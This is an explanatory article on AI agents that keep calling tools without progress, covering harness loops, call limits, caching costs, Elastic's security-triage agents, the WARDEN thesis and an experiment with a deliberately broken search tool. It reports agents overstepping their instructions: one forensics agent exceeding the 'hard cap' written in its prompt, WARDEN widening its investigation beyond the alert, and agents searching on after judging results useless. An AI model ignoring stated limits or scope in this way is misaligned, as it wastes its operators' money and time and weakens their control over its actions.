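# Runaway tool-call loops in AI agents, and how budgets, stopping rules and human review contain them

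## How an agent's tool-call loop works and how it can fail to end

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a search, query a database or use some other program. Companies use agents to write software, research questions on the web and sort security alerts. An agent can keep calling tools long after the results have stopped improving its answer. The extra calls cost money and take time, and in the worst runs the agent never answers.

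The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the tool calls and can also refuse them or end the run. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

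The history grows at every step, and the model processes all of it each time. The model also decides when to stop, unless someone has set a limit. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's command-line programming agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical". The harness runs the tools the model requests, then calls the model again.

### One alert, four lookups

Security work is a compact example. Large organisations employ analysts to read alerts from their monitoring software, most of which are false alarms. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, who worked as entry-level analysts at a university, describe this job in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. For each alert, an analyst gathers context and then decides whether to close it or pass it to a more senior colleague. This decision is called alert triage. The context comes from enrichment tools, which are read-only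 lookups that report, for instance, the reputation of an internet address or the owner of a laptop.

The three researchers built an agent to do the lookups. On one real ticket, about a university machine in contact with a suspected attacker's server, the agent made five lookups, each of which returned new information, and then wrote its report. It pulled the network logs, checked the server's reputation, found the machine's internal address, used that address to find the device, and used the device's name to find its owner.

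Now an invented alert that goes less well. At ten past two in the morning, someone logs in to a payroll clerk's account from an address the company has never seen. Either the clerk did it or somebody has the clerk's password. The agent makes four calls:

1. It looks up the address in a reputation service. Nobody has reported the address for abuse, and it belongs to a commercial VPN, a service that relays its customers' traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere.
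2. It looks up the account's login history. The clerk has never used a VPN before, but someone approved this login on the clerk's own phone.
3. It looks up the address in a second reputation service. Nobody has reported it there either.
4. It looks up who registered the address. The VPN company did, as the result of call 1 already showed.

After call 2, the agent has all the useful information its tools can supply. It still doesn't know whether the clerk has started using a VPN or approved a stranger's login while half asleep, and the clerk is the person to ask. Calls 3 and 4 look diligent because they ran without error and returned new text, but they didn't help resolve the case. The agent can always find another lookup to run, such as querying a third reputation service.

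### Loops without a bound and loops without progress

Two different faults can keep an agent going, and it is easy to fix one and believe you have fixed both.

An unbounded loop is a loop that no fixed limit in the software is certain to end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an open-source project called bisheng. One of its functions calls the model, adds any web search the model requested to the history, and repeats this for as long as the replies end in tool requests. The function has no maximum number of calls and no timeout. It may finish normally every day for a year, because the model usually stops requesting tools, but Hou and colleagues still consider the loop unbounded because its exit depends on the model's output. A programmer can repair this software fault with a call limit, a maximum number of tool calls per task that the harness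 enforces. Most agent frameworks offer one.

A no-progress loop is a run of tool calls that no longer improves the agent's assessment, whether or not a limit will eventually end it. The agent's decisions cause it. Hou and colleagues exclude "purely semantic no-progress behavior" from their study because nobody can find it by reading source code. In the case of the clerk's alert, the same lines of code produced the two useful calls and the two useless ones. A call limit ends an unbounded loop but only shortens a no-progress loop. After its two useful calls, that agent would waste 18 more under a limit of 20 and two more under a limit of four.

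No-progress calls are common. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, collected 221 runs by two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take many searches and page reads to answer. They had another language model mark every call that could be deleted, or merged into its neighbour, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. It found such calls in 82.8% of the runs, and they made up 68.0% of all calls. These shares rest on a model's judgement. On a separate set of 7,964 calls, a mechanical test for near-identical repeats flagged 1,307, and the judging model had marked 99.8% of those as removable. This supports its judgement of repeats, which are easy to spot, but gives little evidence about its judgement of other calls.

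Within the runs that contained waste, Ye and colleagues distinguish calls that bring nothing new (in 90.7% of these runs), calls that repeat an earlier call (63.4%), and side searches that the agent makes while ignoring a clue it already has (41.5%). The rarer the kind of waste, the more often the agent answered wrongly, from 42.2% of the runs with calls that brought nothing new to 68.1% of those with repeats and 73.7% of those with an ignored clue. Hard questions probably produce both the waste and the wrong answers, so the figures don't show that the waste caused the wrong answers. In one run, the link to a World Bank table with the relevant figures came up in six searches, but the agent never opened it. It used all 20 of its permitted calls, of which five had advanced the task, and gave no answer.

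*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) also reports outright repetition. Agents running on Gemini-3-Flash made the same call with identical arguments at least twice in 30–45% of tasks, often right after the call had failed or returned nothing. When the agent planned its calls ahead and replanned only when necessary, the rate fell to 1.9% on one set of questions and 5.9% on another, so some of the repetition seems to come from choosing afresh at every step. Ye and colleagues also suspect training, because wasted calls were about as common in the larger model as in the smaller one, and training of this kind typically rewards a correct final answer without penalizing calls.

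### Why the cost grows faster than the number of calls

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model reads 1,000 tokens at step 1, 2,000 at step 2, and so on. Over *n* steps it reads 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. That is 55,000 tokens for 10 steps and 1,275,000 for 50 steps, so a run with five times as many steps reads about 23 times as many tokens.

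Measured runs show the same tendency in a milder form. The smaller model that Ye and colleagues diagnosed made an average of 8.26 calls per GAIA question and processed 104,400 tokens of context. After they trained it to use tools more sparingly, it made 3.42 calls and processed 34,600 tokens. Before that training, it had therefore made 2.4 times as many calls and processed 3 times as many tokens. The difference between these ratios is smaller than the formula suggests, partly because the remaining calls returned longer results.

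Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. When a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the saved computation for those tokens and charge less for them. This suits agents well because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds to it. For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a token and usually 0.1 times to read it back. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the same standard rates, but reads on Claude Fable 5.2 are only 0.025 times the normal price. The table recalculates the example at these rates, excluding the model's output, in units of the price of one ordinary input token.

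| Steps | No caching | Cached reads at 0.1 | Cached reads at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | 17,000 | 13,625 |
| 50 | 1,275,000 | 185,000 | 93,125 |
| Increase | 23-fold | 11-fold | 7-fold |

Caching saves a lot, especially on long runs. But the number of steps increased only fivefold, so the cost still grows faster than the steps do. Bolin writes that with cache hits the work of running the model grows linearly. That is a fair description of the computation, but the bill grows faster because the provider charges for every cached token again at every step. exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic* breaks down an ordinary programming session that cost $12.93, and by the end cached reads made up 87% of the total. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* puts cached reads at $16.31 of the $21.34 cost of a 100-turn session on Claude Opus 5. Alderson estimates that cutting the number of turns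 by 10% lowers the cost of a run by about 16%.

Caching can also fail, and a team can easily miss it. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings from caching of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks across three providers. In *Silent and Costly* (2026), Zhang, Guo and colleagues studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents, and found that 108 had produced no error message. Their opening example is a different program, PrivateGPT, which put the current time, including fractions of a second, at the start of its instructions. No two prompts began alike, so the cache never helped and the bill was higher, though the answers were still correct.

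### How a run ends, and the two ways to get it wrong

A run can end in an answer, a forced stop or a referral. For the clerk's alert, an answer would be a decision either to close it or to treat it as an attack.

In a forced stop, the harness ends the run, typically at a limit. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, a run that hits its limit on turns or spending returns an error label without the final text that a normal run returns. A developer can resume the session with a higher limit. Otherwise, the analyst who opens the clerk's alert the next morning finds a log of lookups but no conclusion.

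A referral ends the task by recommending human review, with the evidence and the open question attached. Here it might read: "The login came from a VPN address with no abuse reports and was approved on the clerk's phone. This is the first VPN use on this account. Please ask the clerk." The loop allows this because the harness handles a referral the same way as an answer, as a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that the last message of a run may be a question to the user.

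However, instructions can keep an agent from stopping when it has unresolved questions. GitHub describes an "autopilot" mode for unattended work. If the model stops without declaring the task complete, the harness inserts a message telling it to keep working and to make decisions itself rather than declare completion with questions still open. That is reasonable for a programming chore, but an agent handling the clerk's alert under the same instruction could only guess or keep searching.

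However the loop ends, it can end too late or too early. The agent stopped too late when it went on to make calls 3 and 4. It would have stopped too early if it had closed the alert after call 1 based on a clean reputation, without learning that the clerk had never used a VPN.

Banstola and colleagues saw their agent stop too early on a real ticket. The alert, triggered by the word "reverse", reported a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent took the alert's label and the bad reputation of the sender's address as strong evidence, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. An analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. That one extra lookup showed that the request was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

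Stronger models can also stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason at length, on buying the best product for a customer in a simulated online shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. When the shop moved its own favourites to the front, the model failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on page 1 with a product that was acceptable but not the best. Without this reordering, the same model bought the best product in 90% of runs, so it was able to do the task. Stopping at the first acceptable option is sound only when nobody has manipulated the order, and attackers, like shops, have some control over what an investigator sees first.

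An agent's decision to stop may have little to do with the state of the evidence. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that in 65.6% of runs on the AutoLab benchmark, the agent stopped on its own, at a median of 32% of its budget. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not their results were still improving. Only 26% of those last submissions were the best of the run so far, compared with 47% of earlier ones.

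This makes it awkward to fix the late error by reducing the number of calls. Ye and colleagues tested their three models, which were designed to make fewer calls, on four further sets of questions, most of which needed only two linked facts. The smallest and largest models kept their success rates with fewer calls, but the middle one, which had cut its calls the most, got more answers wrong. A stopping rule, meaning a condition on the evidence or the budget that ends the gathering of information, therefore has to distinguish a call like the clerk's login history from one like the second reputation check before the agent makes it. A count of calls can't make that distinction, but estimating the next call's expected information gain, or how much it is likely to add, is at least an attempt to.

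## Elastic's security agents that made up to 19 model calls for work that needed 8

The security team at Elastic, which sells search and security software, read its AI agents' logs to find out which model calls were useful. The team runs 14 agents on alerts from the company's own laptops, servers and cloud accounts. In July 2026, Elastic reported that the agents reached correct verdicts but made up to 19 model calls for work that needed 8. After the team rewrote one agent's instructions, the same kind of alert took 7 to 9 calls.

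These figures count model calls, not tool calls. Each model call produces one reply, which may request one or more lookups or contain only reasoning. Unlike Codex, Elastic's agents can evidently continue after a reply that requests no tools, so they can waste many model calls while making few tool calls.

### What happens before any agent starts

In the pipeline Elastic describes, every alert first goes to a workflow, an ordinary program with no model in it. If the alert involves an internet address, the workflow runs up to 16 fixed queries to check whether the address belongs to known company equipment. Elastic was already running checks like these before it had any agents, for instance to see whether a company laptop had connected from the address or whether an approved supplier owned it. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert without using any tokens.

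Fixed queries can't loop, but they can close an alert too early. One query looks for any sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours that Okta, the company's login service, rated low-risk. As printed, it doesn't check whose sign-in it was. If a colleague of the payroll clerk had used the same commercial VPN address the evening before, the query could close the clerk's alert before an agent looked at it.

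For the alerts that remain, the workflow queries more than 20 data sources and writes the results into a note. The note covers the user's role, where and on which devices they logged in over the past week, the address's activity across cloud services, and other alerts from the past 72 hours. It would already include the clerk's login history, which the agent in the earlier example had to request.

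An initial triage agent with a few tools reads the note and gives a verdict. If the verdict is a false positive with high confidence, the workflow closes the alert. This triage takes about 50,000 tokens, while a general-purpose agent can use 500,000 or more. Otherwise, the workflow opens a case and sends it to whichever of 11 specialised agents fit the alert. These agents collect facts, and their instructions forbid them to judge whether the activity is malicious.

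A final review agent then reads the case and writes the verdict. It can search Elastic's published threat research, but it has no tool for querying more data. Withholding the tool prevents extra queries more reliably than an instruction would, because the agent can't make them without it. The case stays open for an analyst unless the verdict is again a high-confidence false positive, so uncertain cases go to human review by default.

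### Most of the extra model calls used no tool

In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compared two agents on the same four alerts from Macs. One agent had the investigation method written into its instructions. The other had short instructions and a library of 14 "skills", files of investigation methods that it could load as needed.

| Average per alert | Method in the instructions | Method loaded on demand |
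|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 4 | 12 |
| Share of model calls with no tool call | about 25% | about 57–60% |
| Tokens | 43,333 | 346,767 |
| Time | 41 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Runs that traced which programs had started the suspicious one | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

These shares work out to about one model call without a tool per run for the first agent and about seven for the second. Model calls that used a tool rose only from three to five, and one of the two extra calls just loaded the skill file. A limit on tool calls would therefore have prevented very little of this waste. At roughly 29,000 tokens per model call, the seven calls without a tool processed about 200,000 tokens and gathered no evidence. The second agent, which made more model calls, also investigated less deeply than the first in half of its runs.

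The sample is tiny, with four alerts and one run each, and Jewitt asks readers to treat the ratios only as "directionally correct". Nearly all of the team's runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind Anthropic's current models, and a newer model might deliberate less or more.

### The five steps

The procedure that Elastic recommends for finding such waste is simple enough for any team that keeps logs:

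1. **Measure the baseline.** The team records model calls and tokens per run, typically over two weeks. It uses the median because one runaway run can distort the mean. It also looks at the spread, since a two- or threefold difference between similar alerts suggests that the agent is improvising its method.
2. **Collect test runs.** Two to four per agent are enough to show patterns. At least one should be an alert that the team suspects the agent handles badly.
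3. **Read the logs.** The team compares each run with a list of known symptoms.
4. **Rewrite the instructions and test again.** The same alerts go through the new version outside production. The number of calls has to fall without a loss of quality in the reports.
5. **Keep measuring.** If average tokens rise more than 20% above the baseline, or model calls climb for a week or two, the team goes back to the second step.

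The table gives the main symptoms from the third step, with the kind of call that each one wastes.

| Symptom in the log | Wasted calls | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a lookup to "confirm" the result | Tool and model | Never repeat a lookup whose result is already in the conversation |
| The agent looks up a user or machine that the note already covers | Tool and model | Cite the note |
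| The agent asks the database which fields it has | Tool and model | Use the fields listed here |
| A query fails on a wrong field name or on capital letters | Tool and model | Use these fields for this data source, and ignore case |
| Most model calls request no tool | Model only | Do this next, at each stage |
| The agent keeps finding one more thing to check | Both | Complete these steps, then give the verdict |

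The figure of 19 calls comes from the last symptom. One forensics agent had instructions that set a target of 5–10 rounds and added "Hard cap: 12 rounds". It made 14–19 model calls anyway. After every call it found another check to make, "each one individually justifiable". The cap was only text in the prompt, so the harness didn't enforce it, and Elastic mentions no counter that the agent could consult. The meaning of "round" was also unclear, because in Elastic's own statistics a round is an exchange with the user, and an automated run always has one.

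The team replaced the cap with three steps. The agent retrieves the details of the suspicious program, traces the program that started it, and checks related behaviour by the same user and machine. It then gives its verdict, even if some hypotheses remain open. With these instructions, the number of model calls fell to 7–9.

This checklist is a blunt stopping rule because it ends the run once the agent has gathered the named evidence, whatever that evidence shows. For example, a malicious installer might open a command shell, which then starts the program that sets off the alert. Tracing one step back leads to the shell, an ordinary part of the system, so the agent would finish without finding the installer one step further back. The fourth step of the procedure should catch such failures, but two to four test runs are unlikely to include a rare kind of attack.

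The fall from 14–19 model calls to 7–9 comes from only one of the 14 agents and one class of alert, and the team didn't run the old and new instructions side by side. The two ranges suggest a cut of about half, though Elastic advertises 60%. The effect on the number of calls is still believable, because the ranges don't overlap and nothing else obvious explains so large a drop.

Elastic gives less evidence for the claim that the verdicts were correct all along. It reports no accuracy figure from before or after the change. In the pipeline it describes, forensics agents aren't supposed to give verdicts at all, so it's hard to know what a correct one would be.

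### From 60% to 92% agreement with the analysts

In August 2026, Musquez reported in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that the verdicts of a separate workflow with three agents had gone from 60% to 92% correct. The earlier agents saw only the current alert and whatever they found in the logs. They were wrong so often that analysts stopped reading their summaries.

The team kept the same model and gave it more context. For each alert, the workflow now fetches the investigation guide that the detection rule's author wrote. It also fetches analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days, and personnel data such as whether the user joined in the past 90 days or will leave in the next 90. Musquez credits this context for the improvement. Only one of the three agents can run lookups. The other two, one that searches past cases for patterns and one that writes the summary,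 have no tools.

"Correct" here means the agent's verdict matched the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. This measure is convenient but weak, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often an agent misses an attack. To show why past cases matter, Musquez imagines a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would score 96% on that rule and miss the other two alerts. An agent that is given a record of past closures can easily repeat the usual answer.

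The two percentages also come from different conditions. When the figure was 60%, the analysts were ignoring the agents and judging for themselves, but by the time it reached 92% they were reading the summary, checking it and closing the case. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) found that analysts with an agent's help were less careful about emails that the agent considered harmless, and agreed with it much more often than the control group did. The trial favoured the agent overall, and its analysts remained just as careful about emails the agent flagged as malicious. Still, the finding is a reason to suspect that part of the rise at Elastic came from analysts becoming more inclined to agree with the agents. The team later added a button that closes a case and marks the AI as correct in one click, which is likely to strengthen that tendency.

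Musquez does not give the number of cases, and Elastic made several changes at once without a control group. Elastic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it added triage agents called AlertZero to its security product in November, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog*. A stronger test runs competing systems on identical alerts, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) does with 1,247 of them. Some of the improvement is probably still real, because the earlier agents could not have found out from the logs how a colleague had judged the same kind of alert the week before.

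Musquez has since described the team's decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. Presumably no analyst picks a closing reason for those cases, which would mean the team can't check them by measuring how often the AI agrees with analysts.

### Does context in advance make lookups unnecessary?

Supplying context in advance saves model calls in Elastic's pipeline, because the model no longer has to reread the whole history just to request the next lookup. It doesn't reduce the number of lookups and may well increase it, since the workflow queries its 20-odd sources for every alert that remains after the first checks, including sources that turn out not to matter. For predictable questions, the saving in model calls is clearly worth any extra lookups.

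Agents also look things up when they already have the answer. According to Elastic, agents frequently queried the same users and machines again, although the results were in the note at the start of their prompt, and stopped when the instructions told them to. Similarly, the clerk's agent already had a clean result when it ran the second reputation check. More context in the prompt would not have removed its tendency to check again. The instruction not to repeat lookups might not have covered that check either, because the second service was technically a new source.

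Other lookups are hard to prepare in advance because they depend on earlier results. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), based on 14 months in a university security team, describes how tracing a machine to its owner takes a chain of such lookups. Elastic's workflow runs a short chain of this kind, finding a laptop's owner and then fetching the owner's profile. A workflow can do this when the steps are always the same, but not when someone has to interpret one result to know what to look up next.

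Analysts also differ in how much they fetch, whereas enrichment in advance always runs the full set of checks. Some of the analysts Banstola and colleagues observed checked every outside address before opening the internal logs. Others identified the machine first and dropped the remaining checks once the traffic had an ordinary explanation, such as a software update.

The context that helped Elastic's verdicts, such as past closures and personnel data, mostly changed how likely an innocent explanation was. If ten earlier VPN alerts had all come from employees on holiday, the clerk's login would look less worrying, but that history still wouldn't show whether the clerk knowingly approved the login.

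### An agent that investigated more than the alert

WARDEN, an agent that works with less context and looser instructions, went wrong in a slightly different way. In *WARDEN*, a master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Zane (2026) tested it on 60 real alerts from a working security team. Like Elastic's pipeline, it begins with fixed checks, which closed nine alerts in about 0.1 seconds each and left 51 for the agent to investigate. The agent has a list of relevant evidence for each type of alert, but it decides in what order and how deeply to investigate.

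Zane noticed occasional "investigation scope expansion". In one case, an administrator had removed 13 accounts from the most powerful user group on a company's network. The agent took nine steps and almost five minutes. It found that most of the accounts were already deactivated and nobody had added new ones. It couldn't determine where the administrator had logged in from, so it rightly recommended human review.

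It also found that former employees had kept their privileges for years and that a security scanner had rights it should never have had. Four of its seven recommendations dealt with such problems, for example by calling for regular reviews of who belongs to privileged groups. These findings were new and useful to the company, but they didn't help decide whether this alert was an attack. A filter for repeated calls would have let them all through, along with most of the "justifiable" checks by Elastic's forensics agent.

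It's hard to tell how much time and how many tokens the extra calls use. Zane says they cause part of the delay and can use up much of the token budget. But the harness recorded only the first prompt and the final reply of each investigation, an average of 1,226 tokens, and not the calls in between. A second agent that reviews doubtful or serious cases also took time. Investigations with that review averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 9 seconds for those without it.

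The analysts who used WARDEN rated 54 of the 60 results as good and five as partly good, meaning that the verdict was correct but cluttered with marginal findings. However, the analysts chose which alerts to submit, and in 32 of the 60 cases the agent recommended human review, which is a less definite conclusion.

Zane's proposed remedies are to instruct the agent to stick to the alert and to look up the affected machine's user and purpose automatically at the start of each investigation. Elastic does something close to both. In the administrator's case, a change ticket showing that somebody had approved the removals would probably have been the most useful thing to fetch in advance. WARDEN could only recommend that an analyst look for one.

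## An experiment in which agents judged results useless and kept searching

Elastic's and WARDEN's logs contain many calls that didn't help, but they don't show whether the agents could tell. If an agent can't tell, its judgment needs improving, but if it can and keeps searching anyway, the system needs a way to act on that judgment. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool designed to fail, and recorded how the agents rated each result and what they did next.

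### Eight actions and a broken search tool

The tasks come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two linked facts to answer. Each question has its own library of ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contain the facts. The agent can search the library, look up a keyword in the article it has open, or finish with an answer. It can take up to eight actions, including submitting the answer, so it can see at most seven results before answering. An agent that uses all eight without answering gets no credit. The basic instructions include neither the limit nor this penalty.

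The researchers make the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's library. An agent asking about a film might get a paragraph about a river. They use six patterns of failure so that an agent can't do well on all of them by always giving up or by never giving up.

| Pattern | What the tool returns |
|---|---|
| No failure | Real results throughout |
| Permanent failure | Irrelevant paragraphs throughout |
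| Recovery after one, two or three failures (three patterns) | Irrelevant paragraphs, then real results |
| Late failure | Two real results, then irrelevant paragraphs |

Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents: three small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), the larger Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. Most of them worked through 300 questions under every pattern, but Claude Sonnet 5 did 100.

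Asking an agent whether its search is working could prompt it to stop, so the researchers ask in a copy of the conversation. The model must describe the latest result in one word, "useful" or "useless". The harness records the answer and discards the copy, and the agent continues from the original conversation, which doesn't contain the question.

### The agents could tell, and searched on

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most models called a result useful 77–98% of the time when a search first returned one of the two paragraphs with the needed facts, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such results useful only 57% of the time, and Search-R1 called 89% of all real results useless, so its judgments carry little information.

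The table shows what the agents did under permanent failure after they had judged five results in a row useless. By then they had used five of their eight actions.

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions it then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

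Five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of these questions. The count for Qwen2.5-7B is low because it had often answered already, typically after a single useless result. On the remaining questions, it kept searching like the others.

In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled a fact it needed for the answer, that a person named Barlow was in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions. When the harness made it answer the same question after five useless results, it answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues picked this example by a fixed rule, but the rule required the forced answer to be right, so it is a favourable case. Over all 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 114 (40%) right from memory alone when forced to answer after five useless results. It almost never answered these questions otherwise.

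The small models gained less. Answering at that point succeeded 15–17% of the time, and carrying on at most 7%.

### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that stops may still be ignoring the evidence. It might always answer at its sixth action, for example, or always wait for its last one. Success rates can't distinguish these habits from sensible use of the evidence, because all of them can produce the same score. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them with a measure they call the time-matched contrast, which compares agents at the same step but with different histories.

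Suppose an agent has seen five results and is choosing its sixth action. In history A, it judged all five useless. In history B, it judged the second useful and the other four useless. Both histories cover the same amount of time and end with a useless result, but the current run of useless results is five long in A and three in B. Four hypothetical agents would behave as follows.

| Agent's habit | Answers in A | Answers in B | Contrast |
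|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at its sixth action | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Waits for the last permitted action | No | No | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | Yes | No | +1 |
| Answers at its sixth action if it has found anything useful | No | Yes | −1 |

The contrast is the share of A-type histories in which the agent answers, minus the share of B-type histories in which it does. The researchers compute it after three, four, five and six results and pool the values. An agent that perfectly follows a rule of five never stops after three or four results, so its pooled contrast can't reach +1. In a simulation, it scored +0.38.

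The four open models other than Search-R1 scored between −0.02 and −0.11 without intervention. A slightly negative score isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that already has one of the two facts has more reason to answer. In a separate analysis that accounted for this, each additional judgment that a result was useless still did not make the small models more likely to answer, and if anything lowered the chance by one or two percentage points.

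The researchers had first planned a simpler measure, comparing how often an agent answers after four or five failures with how often it answers after one or two. This was misleading because, when the tool fails from the start, the run of failures grows with time, so an agent that responds only to elapsed time appears to respond to evidence. A simulated agent of that kind scored +0.50 on the measure. Because Zhang and colleagues devised the time-matched contrast after some of the results were in, they fixed their predictions for it in advance and ran 300 fresh questions. All 19 tests came out as predicted. They kept the record of predictions themselves rather than depositing it with a third party.

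### What the instructions changed

To test whether the agents lacked information, the researchers tried several additions to the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns, and includes the enforced rule for comparison.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
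| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Permission and stated budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Permission, budget and price per call | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Permission and rule in words | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
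| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

An agent might keep searching because it treats a source as required for an answer. Telling the agents that they could use their own knowledge barely changed the behavior of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but at the wrong times. In tests where the tool recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of the questions before it had seen a real result.

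The **stated budget** prompt gave the limit of eight actions, warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and showed how many actions remained. It raised success for all four models. It also led the small models to answer close to the deadline, and under permanent failure they gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. Waiting would be sensible if calls were free, because one more result can't hurt, but each call costs money. A deadline therefore works well only if the limit is well chosen. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 16 actions instead of eight, the small models waited until the sixteenth to answer.

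The next prompt added that each search deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point. Despite the penalty, the small models still mostly answered at the deadline and did no better than with the budget alone. Only Qwen3-32B's stopping depended on the evidence at all, with a contrast of +0.09.

This prompt told the agents to stop consulting the library after five consecutive useless results. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed the rule, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Elastic's forensics agent also exceeded the cap in its prompt.

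The running-count condition tested whether the agents judged each result correctly but lost count. At every step, the harness added the latest judgment and the current count to the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The contrasts stayed negative, from −0.14 to −0.24. Qwen2.5-7B's success nearly doubled, but only because it answered early regardless of the count.

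The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with only two of these prompts, on 200 questions. When the prompt stated the rule in words, the model answered 56.5% of the questions under permanent failure and followed the evidence only slightly. When the prompt gave the budget and the price, it answered 98.5% of them. Its average success rose to 66.3%, compared with 51.8% with nothing added and 61.1% with the enforced rule. The lead over the enforced rule may not be real, because the later runs corrected formatting errors that had spoiled about 4–5% of the earlier ones. The gain over the unaided agent is too large for those corrections to explain. The model's contrast was close to zero, so it was still not stopping on the evidence. For someone who cares only about correct answers, a few sentences in the prompt might have been enough with this model.

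Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a backup search that never failed, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed permanently, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched to the backup at the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, and it answered 5% of the questions correctly. That rose to 22% when the harness disabled the broken tool after the agent had judged five results useless.

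### The harness takes the decision

For the enforced rule, the harness keeps the count and acts on it:

1. After each result, it asks a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful.
2. If the reply is "useless", the harness adds one to the count. After any other reply, it sets the count back to zero.
3. When the count reaches five, the harness withdraws the search tools for one turn and tells the agent to give its final answer.

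Zhang and colleagues chose the number five using 100 practice questions. Their rule resembles Wald's sequential test, which also collects evidence until it is strong enough to support a decision, but is cruder. The rule doesn't account for how likely a tool is to recover or how bad a wrong answer would be.

The rule raised average success by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the four open models in the table above and by 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the gain came from permanent failure, where success rose from 0% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 3% to 27% for Qwen3-32B. Such a rule could also cut off searches that were about to succeed, so the researchers checked for losses of more than five points in the patterns where the tool worked or recovered. They could rule out such losses in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the two exceptions, both for Qwen3-8B, missed by a narrow margin.

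The difference between a deadline and a rule is clearest when the budget doubles. These figures are for two of the small models under permanent failure.

| | Middle answer comes at action: 8 allowed / 16 allowed | Tool calls per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, budget stated | 8 / 16 | 7.0 / 14.4 | 5.7% / 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule enforced | 6 / 6 | 5.1 / 5.2 | 14.3% / 17.0% |
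| Qwen3-8B, budget stated | 8 / 16 | 5.8 / 12.0 | 20.3% / 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule enforced | 6 / 6 | 5.1 / 5.5 | 15.3% / 16.0% |

Doubling the allowance under a stated budget roughly doubled the calls without producing more correct answers, while doubling it under the rule changed almost nothing. Qwen3-32B fell in between. With a stated budget, it made 46% more calls, but its median answer came only one action later, at the seventh instead of the sixth. Qwen2.5-7B answered early under the rule with either allowance, usually before the count could reach five. The rule can't help an agent that stops too soon. Qwen2.5-7B did much better with the budget and the rule together because the budget kept it from answering too early and the rule kept it from searching too long.

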